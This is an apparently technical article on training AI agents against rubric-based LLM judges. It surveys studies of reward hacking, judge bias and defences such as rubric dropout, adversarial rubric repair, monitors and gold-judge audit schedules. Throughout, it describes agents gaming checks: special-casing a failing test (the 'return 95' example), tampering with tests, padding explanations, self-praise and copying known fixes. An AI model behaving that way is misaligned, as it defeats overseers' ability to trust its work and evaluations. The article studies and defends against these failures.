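| Item | Weight | Remove the expired discount | Return 95 whenever the total is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
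| The edit changes the discount code and no test | 3 | Met | Met |
| The agent opened the discount file before editing | 2 | Met | Met |
| The explanation names a cause for the wrong total | 2 | Met | Met |
| The function will return 95 for the basket in the test | 3 | Met | Met |
| The edit changes at most ten lines | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Total | 11 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The second edit gets full marks, although the expired discount still applies to all other baskets. The judge applied all five items correctly, so a more accurate judge would give the same totals. The fault is in the rubric, which has no item covering other baskets.

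A judge can also misapply a sound item, and a more accurate judge would help with this kind of error. Suppose the third item instead requires the explanation to name the expired discount and the file that gives its end date. The agent writes only that "the discount is out of date", but the judge marks the item as met.

If $S^*$ is the total that a judge would give without mistakes, and $q$ is the action's true value, the two errors add up:

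$$S - q = (S - S^*) + (S^* - q)$$

The first bracket is the judge's error, which a designer can reduce with a better judge or simpler items. The second is the rubric's error, and fixing it requires new or reworded items.

### Measuring both errors during training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in single answers to medical and science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using a separate rubric for each question. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, and the gold judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

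Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the items that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Model quality followed the same pattern on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though its training reward kept rising. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last checkpoint.

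The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items by the judge's mistake:

- In 36% of cases, the item had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied but didn't state.
- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or a general match in topic, in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. A judge of agent steps could plausibly make all three. For example, it might credit an agent with checking a discount's end date when the agent had only opened a file about discounts. Splitting items with several parts should reduce the most common kind of mistake, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test that.

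The rubric's own error was measured by comparing the original model with the medical model trained in the run with the more accurate training judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

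The likely reason is that the rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Newer judges tend to penalise padding, so the panel's preference for the original model may partly reflect the length of the trained model's answers. But those answers were also worse in that they contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing the balance of rubric items would change the result, and they trained only one model per setting.

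### Training against a bias of known size

The panel in that study may have had biases of its own. Wang and colleagues, who separated a judge's score into true value, bias and noise, got around this problem by adding a bias that they could measure. They trained Qwen3-4B on single answers with the reward

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. Qwen3.5-27B provided both values. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a fixed format. The researchers tried each of them on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, which made eight runs. The clean score served as the gold score, although it still contains any bias that Qwen3.5-27B already had.

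In six of the eight runs, the training reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The researchers marked the start of hacking as the step by which the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds. This ranged from step 68 to step 478. In the other two runs, the model never learned to exploit the bias, probably because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

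On the instruction-following data, hacking started at step 116 for the favoured words, 301 for the format and 478 for self-praise. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, while the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers. This suggests that an agent will exploit a bias sooner if the feature the judge favours often accompanies good work. Long explanations and extra searches could be such features. The different start times also mean that an audit in the first few hundred steps can miss a hack that appears later.

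The hacking also made the model worse at its task. On a separate instruction-following benchmark, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without the self-praise bonus, and 23.7 after training with it.

### Removing items at random

An agent gains most from a shortcut when the same rubric items count in every update. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removed a random share of the items from the reward at each training step. All the answers to one question were scored on the same remaining items, so GRPO could still compare them.

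In a hypothetical example, one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single heavily weighted item, and another leads by 1 point on each of four items. If dropout removes each item independently with a 50% chance, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of only 1. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on one item. The researchers offer this as an intuition rather than an established explanation. Because noise averages out, dropout may slow the learning of a shortcut without stopping it.

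The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained to answer medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, was the gold judge. Both also scored the models on benchmarks outside the training data. Without dropout, the largest medical model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it on the same benchmark rose to 72%. In science, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak. The table gives averages for the largest models over steps 400 to 600.

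| Items removed | Medicine: gold score | Medicine: items credited only by the training judge | Science: gold score | Science: items credited only by the training judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Yang and colleagues recommend removing 30 to 50% of the items. In a wider test on medicine, removing 60% gave a gold score half a point lower than removing none. Even the best setting only slowed the decline. The science model lost 16.4 points from its peak when half the items were removed, compared with 21.5 when none were.

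Runs reached about the same peak score with or without dropout. A designer who stopped training at the peak would therefore gain little from dropout, but finding the peak usually requires a gold judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require one. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. This gap shrank while the model was improving. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, it stopped shrinking in mid-training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

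Near-duplicate items weaken dropout. If two items check the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing similar items as a block raised the gold score further at every model size. Giving more weight instead to the items on which a group's answers differ most did worse than no intervention, with a gold score of 27.0% in medicine.

Dropout limits what an agent can gain from any one item that the judge misapplies, but it can't add an item that the rubric lacks. It also suits long rubrics better than short ones. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed had about 26 items each, so removing half would leave 13. Removing 40% of a five-item step rubric leaves only three. If the ban on changing tests is one of the two items removed, the agent can tamper with a test in that update without penalty. Items like this should probably never be dropped,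 although nobody has tested dropout on agents.

### Attacking a rubric before training does

To find missing items, a designer can look for bad work that earns full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated this search in a method called RubricArmor:

1. One model writes a response that meets every item but has a serious defect.
2. A judge confirms that the response gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms the defect.
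3. Another model revises the rubric.
4. The revision replaces the old rubric only if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the change.

The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In the shop example, the attacking model might propose the line that returns 95 whenever the total is 90, and the repair would add an item about other baskets.

In tests on pairs of single answers where one was known to be better, RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the strongest other method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 items, so the gain came mainly from better items. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the flawed response.

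Three small Qwen models trained with RubricArmor's rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures. This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because GPT-4.1 graded the finished models and the researchers didn't report whether the training reward diverged from a gold score. RubricArmor led on every measure that controlled for length or style, so longer answers probably don't explain its advantage.

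*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) stress-tests generated rubrics with tasks that require a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One task is to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence includes no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one item for answering 0.0%, as if the absence of trials meant a probability of zero. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

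A rubric counted as exploited if an attacking model wrote an answer that scored at least as high as the honest one but made claims outside the task's list of permitted ones. Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 tasks, and between 8% and 26% of each model's rubrics were exploited. The range rose to 36% to 98% on a harder set of 45 tasks, chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them. Rubrics based on the lists of permitted claims were never exploited on those 45 tasks, so the tasks can be graded safely. An instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for Sonnet 5's rubrics from 67% to 49%.

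These rates depend heavily on the model that decides whether an answer broke the rules. With the same 45 rubrics and attacks, the rates were 33.3%, 66.7% and 75.6% under three different models. The outcome can also depend on the rubric draft. When Opus 4.8 wrote six drafts for each of the 45 tasks, some but not all drafts were exploited for 27 tasks. A designer should therefore test the rubric they will use as well as the model that writes it.

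Qin and colleagues tested single answers and trained no models, but agents also get tasks they can't honestly complete. If nothing in the shop's files shows whether the discount has expired, the best step may be to ask the owner. A rubric that requires an edit producing 95 would score asking lower than guessing.

### Rubrics for whole runs, patches and searches

Labelled agent runs offer another way to improve a rubric. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly rewrites a rubric so that a fixed judge agrees more often with the known outcomes of whole runs. This can address both errors, by adding a missing criterion or rewording one that the judge misapplies.

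On customer-service runs, the false positive rate was 11.5% with the new rubric and 17.3% with a generic one. The new rubric's rate is a third lower, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half, and the whole difference comes from three runs. The difference in overall agreement could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.248$). A 7-billion-parameter model served as both agent and judge, and no agent was trained against the rubric.

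For code edits, rubric items can be specific to the repository. Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each repository and then write items covering the size and location of the edit, the requirements in the issue, tampering and careless changes, and likely runtime errors. GPT-5 then used the issue and the rubric to score each patch, without running the code or reading the agent's reasoning.

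The highest-scoring of 16 patches was then selected for each problem. With patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B, selecting by rubric score solved 54.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50.2% for a judge that gave one overall score, 39.6% for random selection and 65.6% for perfect selection. With patches by the weaker Qwen3-32B, selecting by rubric score solved 40.6% and selecting by overall score solved 37.1%.

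Some rubric items were too specific. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, and had GPT-5 classify the rubric items they failed. It classified 54% of the failures as useful, for example because the patch had missed the root cause, and 46% as unhelpful, often because the item required one particular fix. Even the developers' own fixes sometimes lost marks for changing the code in a different place than the rubric specified. In training, items like these would discourage valid but unusual repairs.

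This study is close to step rating because the judge scored code before anyone ran it, but the judge scored finished patches rather than single steps. No agent was trained on the scores, and picking the best of 16 patches puts much less pressure on a rubric than thousands of training updates do.

In *ARCO*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on rubric scores for single steps. The agents answered questions by searching a small set of passages. At each step, a second model read the run so far and the proposed action, wrote three criteria, scored the action on each from −1 to 1, and averaged the scores. The researchers kept updating the second model as the agent changed.

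On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two facts, the Qwen3-4B agent trained with ARCO got 42.8% exactly right, compared with 41.0% for the better of two methods that used only outcome rewards. ARCO's accuracy fell to 38.0% when three fixed criteria replaced the ones written for each step. Three methods in which a frozen judge applied a rubric to whole runs reached 32.2 to 38.0%, below both outcome-only methods. With 500 test questions, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so single comparisons are uncertain, but ARCO had the highest accuracy in all six combinations of model and dataset.

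ARCO's rubric model doesn't see an action's result, but its scores are still not approval rewards in the MONA sense, because ARCO trains the model to make the scores in each run add up to the outcome, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an agent could fake the outcome, the rubric model would learn to give high scores to the steps that faked it. Training also credits each action with the scores of later steps. Because the rubric model sees the action before it writes the criteria, two candidate actions at the same point can be scored on different criteria. A designer who wants to compare candidates should fix the criteria before the judge sees any candidate.

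### Why a fixed rubric wears out

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a coding agent improves. One of its experiments trained models to build web pages. Two kinds of static judge scored the pages without operating them, one using rendered screenshots and the other using both screenshots and code. Models trained with these judges learned to write more and more styling and script code to raise their scores. An interactive judge clicked through each page in a browser before scoring it. The model trained with that judge scored higher on test tasks, and the length of its code stayed stable.

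A static judge using a checklist of about 26 items per task ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of individual comparisons. Training relies on comparisons between single outputs, so agreement on model rankings is weak evidence that a rubric will work well as a reward.

The Qwen Team also trained agents to repair software, rewarding them for passing a program's tests. Some agents searched for the original fix instead of working it out. A monitor penalised such shortcuts, and a reviewing model regularly examined new runs and added any new tricks to the monitor's list. Averaged over three benchmarks, agents used a detected shortcut to pass 28.57% of tasks without the monitor and 0.56% with it. Passes without a detected shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53% of tasks. However, the same monitor counted the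 shortcuts, so the shortcut counts leave out any trick it didn't recognise.

Both experiments support updating the reward during training, though they can't show that every fixed reward will fail. With a rubric, the designer can add an item by hand after finding a new trick in a finished run, instead of retraining the judge on outcomes. If the item describes the action rather than its result, the judge can still apply it before the result is known.

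### Writing a rubric for single steps

The first choice is to use items that the judge can answer from the record and the proposed action, with evidence for each. An improved version of the invented shop rubric could look like this:

| Item | Evidence the judge has to give |
|---|---|
| The edit changes no test or expected value | The list of changed files |
| The edit has no special case for the failing test | The conditions that the edit adds or changes |
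| A file that the agent has opened supports the change | The file and line |
| The new code gives the right total for two other baskets | The calculation for each basket |
| The repair needs every changed line | Any line it doesn't need |

The line that returns 95 whenever the total is 90 now fails at least the second and third items, while the 14-line repair can meet all five. The judge can find all this evidence before the edit runs. But in Brown and colleagues' tests, requiring evidence did little to protect a judge from misleading notes. A program should therefore check what it can, such as the list of changed files and whether a quoted line exists.

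A weighted total also lets good work on some items make up for a serious fault on another. With equal weights, an edit that repairs the discount code but weakens a test could still score 0.8. The designer can prevent this by giving any step that fails the first item a total of 0.

The designer can then vary some items between updates. The judge could use two new baskets each time and sometimes skip the last item, but it should always apply the ban on changing tests. All candidate actions at the same point need the same items and baskets. Steps that only gather information need a different rubric, with items such as whether the agent has already read the file.

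The last choice is a holistic check outside training. A gold judge scores a random sample of steps with the rubric and then, in a separate conversation, rates the same steps without it. If the training judge's totals rise above the gold judge's, the training judge is misapplying items, and the designer needs simpler items or a better judge. If the gold judge's own rubric totals rise while its overall ratings fall, the rubric is missing something that matters, and the designer can look for it in the sampled steps.

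## Correcting and rechecking the judge during training

A judge's error rate depends on the actions it rates, and training changes those actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop agent makes two kinds of bad edit. The judge passes 10% of the careless ones and 70% of those that add a special case for the failing test. Before training, 95% of the bad edits are careless, so the judge passes 13% of bad edits overall. If the agent learns to write special cases until they make up 40% of its bad edits, the same judge passes 34%, and the error rate measured before training is no longer accurate.

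Designers can correct a judge in several ways, but researchers have mostly tested these corrections on fixed sets of answers, where no agent is searching for the judge's remaining errors.

### How a fixed judge's errors vary between agents

Li found that judges accept more failed patches from stronger coding agents, and the differences between agents were large. The 35 agents were public configurations of one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and they attempted the same 250 software issues. The table shows how often three judges accepted patches that had failed the project's tests.

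| Judge | Median over 35 agents | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% | 69.0% |

Part of this spread arises because the agents failed on different issues. But after adjusting for the issue, the judges' false positive rates were still 21 to 26 points higher for the more capable half of the agents. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but that increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling these agents' good patches from their bad ones.

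The tests can be wrong too. Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of patches that failed the tests but that most of the judges had accepted, and GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests on 23% of them. That share didn't rise with the agents' capability, so faulty tests probably don't explain the trend, unless GPT-5.5 makes the same mistakes as the judges.

The study compared released agents, not successive checkpoints of one training run, so it doesn't show that training causes the change. Training against a judge would further push the agent towards whatever that judge wrongly accepts. The verdicts were on finished patches, but a judge of single edits would plausibly have the same problem if the agent's bad edits became more convincing.

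### Reusing an old calibration

A designer could label some of the agent's early work, measure the judge's errors on it, and use them to correct later scores. Let $q$ be the share of patches that the judge passes, $f$ the share of bad patches it passes, and $t$ the share of good patches it passes. The estimated share of good patches is then

$$\hat p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

This works only while $f$ and $t$ stay the same. In an invented example, half of an old agent's patches are good, with $f = 0.40$ and $t = 0.80$, so the judge passes 60%. Half of a new agent's patches are also good, but its bad ones are more convincing, so $f$ rises to 0.48. The judge now passes 64%, a false improvement of 4 points. Correcting the new score with the old error rates gives $(0.64 - 0.40)/0.40 = 0.60$ instead of the true 0.50, so the false improvement grows to 10 points.

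Li tried this correction on 20 pairs of related versions with three judges. It made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error about fivefold, from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Dividing by a small number also magnifies sampling noise, but in simulations where the judge's error rates were the same for both versions, the error grew by a factor of only 1.7 on average. The size of the increase is uncertain. In a quarter of the resampled datasets, at least one judge did no better than chance on an old version, so the correction couldn't be used.

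A different kind of recalibration also failed on new data. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) studied customer-service agents in conversations with simulated customers of different temperaments. They used human ratings to adjust the judge's scores for each type of customer. On the data used for the adjustment, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and real task success rose from 0.71 to 0.80. When they left out one type of customer at a time, the correlation was 0.68, lower than with no adjustment.

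The designer can also recalibrate the judge's prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop of comparing the judge's ratings with expert labels, analysing the mismatches and revising the prompt. Repeated rounds can overfit the prompt to the labelled items, so a fair test needs labels on the newest agent's work that were not used to revise the prompt.

### Judges of unfinished coding runs

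A judge that reads part of a run can also be sensitive to which agent produced it. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ways to choose one of eight coding runs for each issue in *Before the Rollout Ends*. One was OpenHands Critic, a model trained on other coding runs to predict success from an unfinished run. With Nemotron 3 Ultra as the agent, the runs it chose solved 57.8 to 60.4% of issues, depending on how much of each run it read, compared with 58.6% for random choice. With Qwen 3.6 27B, they solved 63.4 to 64.6%, compared with 64.5% for random choice.

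SWE-RM, which judges complete runs, was trained mainly on runs by another Qwen model. With SWE-RM, the solve rate was 6.0 points lower than with the best method in the study on Nemotron's runs, and 3.8 points lower on Qwen's. Yao and colleagues consider this consistent with SWE-RM being sensitive to the policy and scaffold that produced the runs. They didn't vary either separately, so SWE-RM may have done poorly for other reasons.

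Their own method scores unfinished runs with a rubric for each task. For training, a stronger model wrote the rubrics from old runs with known results, and a judge used them to score the first 40 turns of each new run. On held-out pairs of old runs, the rubric scores agreed with the tests about which run was better 72.9% of the time. During training, agreement averaged 60.9%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because the agent's behavior was becoming less like the runs used to write the rubrics.

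The trained agent still solved 51.6% of test issues, up from 44.5% before training, while an agent trained on test results for complete runs reached 49.7%. So a drop in agreement doesn't by itself show that training has gone wrong. The researchers chose which checkpoint to keep by running real tests on separate issues, which would have guarded against a decline late in training. Their judge scored a long stretch of work, including the tool outputs, so its accuracy may differ from that of a judge rating one proposed action.

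### Training the judge on biased examples

Zhou and colleagues, who measured twelve biases in pairs of chat answers, also tried to train the biases out of a judge. For most of the biases, they had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers with a cue, such as a confident tone or an invented citation. They then trained the judge with GRPO, rewarding it for choosing the better answer, so it would lose reward if it followed the cue. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

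| Training | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs | Correct preferences reversed by the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Ordinary pairs only | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| With biased examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |

The biased examples account for about 10 of the 16 points by which reversals fell, since ordinary training achieved the rest.

The judge trained on biased examples was more accurate on the edited pairs than on the originals, which learning to ignore the cues would not by itself explain. The editing may have made the wrong answers easier to spot. The judge could also have learned to count the cue against an answer, because most of the training examples and tests attached the cue to the worse answer. Such a judge might mark down an agent for citing a real file or for being confident with good reason. Testing the judge on pairs where the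 better answer has the cue would show whether it had learned to do this.

The judge trained with the biased examples did slightly worse on four general tests of judging, scoring 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than the one trained on ordinary pairs. All these measurements used fixed pairs of finished answers, so they don't show how accurate the judge would be when an agent keeps trying new wording. To train a step judge this way, a designer should make each cue appear equally often on good and bad actions, and add examples from the agent's latest runs.

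### Combining several judges

Averaging judges reduces the errors that they don't share. If $m$ judges have errors with the same standard deviation $s$, and each pair of judges has an error correlation of $\rho$, the average has an error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\rho}$$

Averaging the scores of four judges would halve the error if their errors were independent, but would reduce it by only 8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.8. Averaging would not reduce a bias that all four share.

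Li found examples of both situations. In the customer-service data, GPT-6 Sol favoured one agent and the other three judges favoured the other. On retail tasks, GPT-6 Sol on its own misjudged the difference between the agents by about 27 points. Requiring at least three of the four judges to pass a conversation reduced the error to 0.5 points. On coding patches, the judges tended to err in the same direction. Single judges had an average error of 3.8 points, compared with 4.3 for a majority vote and 3.0 for the average of the judges' stated probabilities.

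Panels may help least when two agents are close in quality, as successive checkpoints often are. Bodhwani and colleagues compared 25 agent configurations. Their main judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with real success, but among pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 points, the judge preferred the worse agent 31% of the time. An average of four judges was wrong about as often, on 27 of 87 such pairs. Ranking only the pairs whose score difference could be distinguished from noise worked better, with an error rate of 14.8%.

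When a model is trained against a panel of judges, it can pick up the errors the judges share. This happened with Yue and Vance's jury of five, when the trained models stopped naming the capitals of former states. The designer should therefore choose judges whose errors differ on the current agent's actions. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee this.

### Letting the judge check claims

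In Shi and colleagues' tests, judges gave better verdicts on finished runs when they could use tools to open files, query a database or run a program instead of relying on the agent's description.

More evidence also seems to help a judge that only reads. Bodhwani and colleagues compared two sets of judging instructions on a large set of conversations in which 40.2% of tasks had failed. When the judge rated how satisfied a customer would feel, without seeing the task or the tool calls, 32.7% of the conversations it approved had failed. When it saw both and had to consider whether the agent had resolved the problem, the share was 20.0%. The judge was also asked a different question in each case, so the extra evidence may not explain the whole improvement.

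The best evidence from training against a judge is the Qwen Team's web-page experiment, in which training worked better when the judge operated the pages. But those pages were finished, and a step judge under MONA can't run the proposed edit to see the result.

Brown and colleagues found that a judge with tools can still defer to a false note. If the judge runs a script from the agent's working folder, the agent may have changed that script. The tools and the records they read should be outside the agent's control.

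### What bias-bounded evaluation guarantees

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, adjust a judge's scores so that irrelevant changes are unlikely to move them far. They start with a fixed set of answers, $D$, and a program that makes random changes that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting one answer. If $D'$ is the set after such a change and $M$ gives the adjusted scores, the guarantee is

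$$\Pr\left[\;\lVert M(D) - M(D')\rVert > \tau\;\right] \le \delta$$

The double bars measure the total change across all the scores, $\tau$ is the largest acceptable change, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of exceeding it. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the total change is more than half a point at most 1% of the time.

The method first estimates $\Delta$, the typical size of the change in the judge's scores. It then pulls all scores towards a central value and adds random noise. The guarantee requires

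$$\Delta\sqrt{2/\delta} < \tau$$

so with these settings $\Delta$ has to be below about 0.035. If reformatting typically moved a judge's scores by 0.5, the method would have to shrink every difference to about 7% of its original size. The noise contributes nothing to this reduction. The theorem sets a maximum for the noise, and the guarantee still holds with much less.

On a fixed benchmark of chat answers, the adjusted scores of four judges had correlations of 61 to 99% with the original rankings. The adjustment kept much of the original order, but this doesn't show that the order was right. For example, shrinking all scores equally would leave a worse answer ahead if it was ahead before.

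Shrinking also does little to stop an agent from exploiting the judge. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the shrinking, so a padded action keeps its full advantage apart from the added noise. Without that division, shrinking would slow both padding and real improvement, as a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy does.

The guarantee also concerns random changes, whereas an agent in training repeats whatever raises its ratings. A phrase that sharply raises ratings but appears in only one of 1,000 random rewrites barely affects $\Delta$ and falls within the 1% allowance, yet the agent could learn to write it every time. Feuer and colleagues state that the guarantee applies only to the fixed set and the chosen kinds of change, and covers unmeasured biases only if their effects are no larger than those of the measured ones. Each training update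 produces actions outside that set. The estimate of $\Delta$ could still be useful for monitoring, because a rise between checkpoints would mean the judge had become more sensitive to irrelevant changes in the agent's work.

### A schedule of checks

Since no correction can cover every action the agent will learn, the designer has to keep measuring the judge while training continues.

1. Before training, choose a gold judge that had no part in training the step judge, and some executable checks, such as hidden software tests. Keep both out of the reward.
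2. Save a set of labelled actions and have the training judge rate it again at every check. A change in these ratings means that the judge or its software has changed.
3. Draw a random sample of actions from the agent's newest runs. Have both judges rate them, and have people label some of them.
4. Repeat the perturbation tests on the new actions, including any phrases or habits that have become common since the last check.
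5. Track the length of explanations and edits, how often the agent expresses confidence or doubt, and the number of new and repeated tool calls.
6. Decide in advance what fall in the gold score or the executable checks will stop training, and how many checks in a row must show it.

Li points out that the saved set in step 2 can't reveal errors the judge makes only on the new agent's work, which is why step 3 needs fresh actions. The executable checks also need wide coverage. Bodhwani and colleagues had a free check of whether each conversation reached its end. It caught every conversation that was cut short, but these made up only 3.5% of the failures.

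They recommend repeating an audit when the judge or the set of agents changes, or when the candidates are close in quality, rather than on fixed dates. During training the agent changes with every update, so the designer needs regular checks and an extra one after any sudden jump in length or number of calls. A single early check isn't enough, since hacking began hundreds of steps into some of Wang and colleagues' runs.

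The samples also have to be large enough. Li calculates that an auditor needs about 780 labelled tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two versions in success on future tasks, if the versions get different results on a quarter of the tasks. Supplementing the labels with a judge's verdicts reduces this to about 610. Graded ratings can need fewer tasks if they vary less from one action to the next.

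### Choosing a checkpoint when the scores diverge

In this invented training run, the designer checks the shop agent every 100 steps. At each check, the agent proposes one action in each of 400 saved situations, all from different tasks, and both judges rate each action. The agent also attempts a separate set of complete tasks with hidden tests.

| Training step | Training score | Gold score | Tasks solved | Words per explanation | Explanations that admit doubt | Calls per task |
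|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 41% | 40 | 30% | 6.0 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 46% | 43 | 29% | 6.2 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 50% | 48 | 27% | 6.3 |
| 300 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 49% | 80 | 25% | 6.4 |
| 400 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 46% | 115 | 24% | 6.3 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 43% | 150 | 23% | 6.4 |

Suppose the difference between two checkpoints' gold ratings in the same situation has a standard deviation of 0.30. The average difference over 400 situations then has a standard error of $0.30/\sqrt{400} = 0.015$. Before training, the designer decided to stop if the gold score was at least 0.03, or two standard errors, below its best at two checks in a row. The score is that far below its best at steps 400 and 500, so training stops at step 500.

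The designer should keep the checkpoint from step 200. Going by the training score alone, the designer would have chosen step 500, where the gold score is 0.05 lower, a difference of more than three standard errors. The gold scores at steps 200 and 300 are too close to tell apart, but explanations had already become much longer by step 300, so the earlier checkpoint is the safer choice. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high, so the designer should score the step 200 checkpoint again on new tasks before reporting 0.68.

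The designer inspects length first, because it tripled after step 200 while the number of calls hardly changed. The designer removes repeated sentences from the step-500 explanations, leaves the plans and actions intact, and has both judges rate them again. Suppose the training score falls from 0.80 to 0.71 and the gold score stays at 0.63. Padding then accounts for 0.09 of the 0.17 gap between the judges. To explain the rest, the designer reads the actions on which the judges still disagree most, and might find edits that add a special case for the failing test.

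After correcting the judge, the designer should test it on labelled step-500 actions that weren't used for the correction, and resume training from step 200. At step 500 the agent already pads its explanations, so training from there with the corrected judge would have to remove that habit.

The pattern would be harder to notice if the gold score had kept rising with the training score while the share of solved tasks fell. The designer would then have to suspect the gold judge too, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the gold judge kept giving high scores to refusals with self-praise. Using the gold judge to pick a checkpoint or correct the training judge also favours agents that suit the gold judge's biases. The designer should therefore hold back one set of tasks until all those choices are made, and then have people review it.
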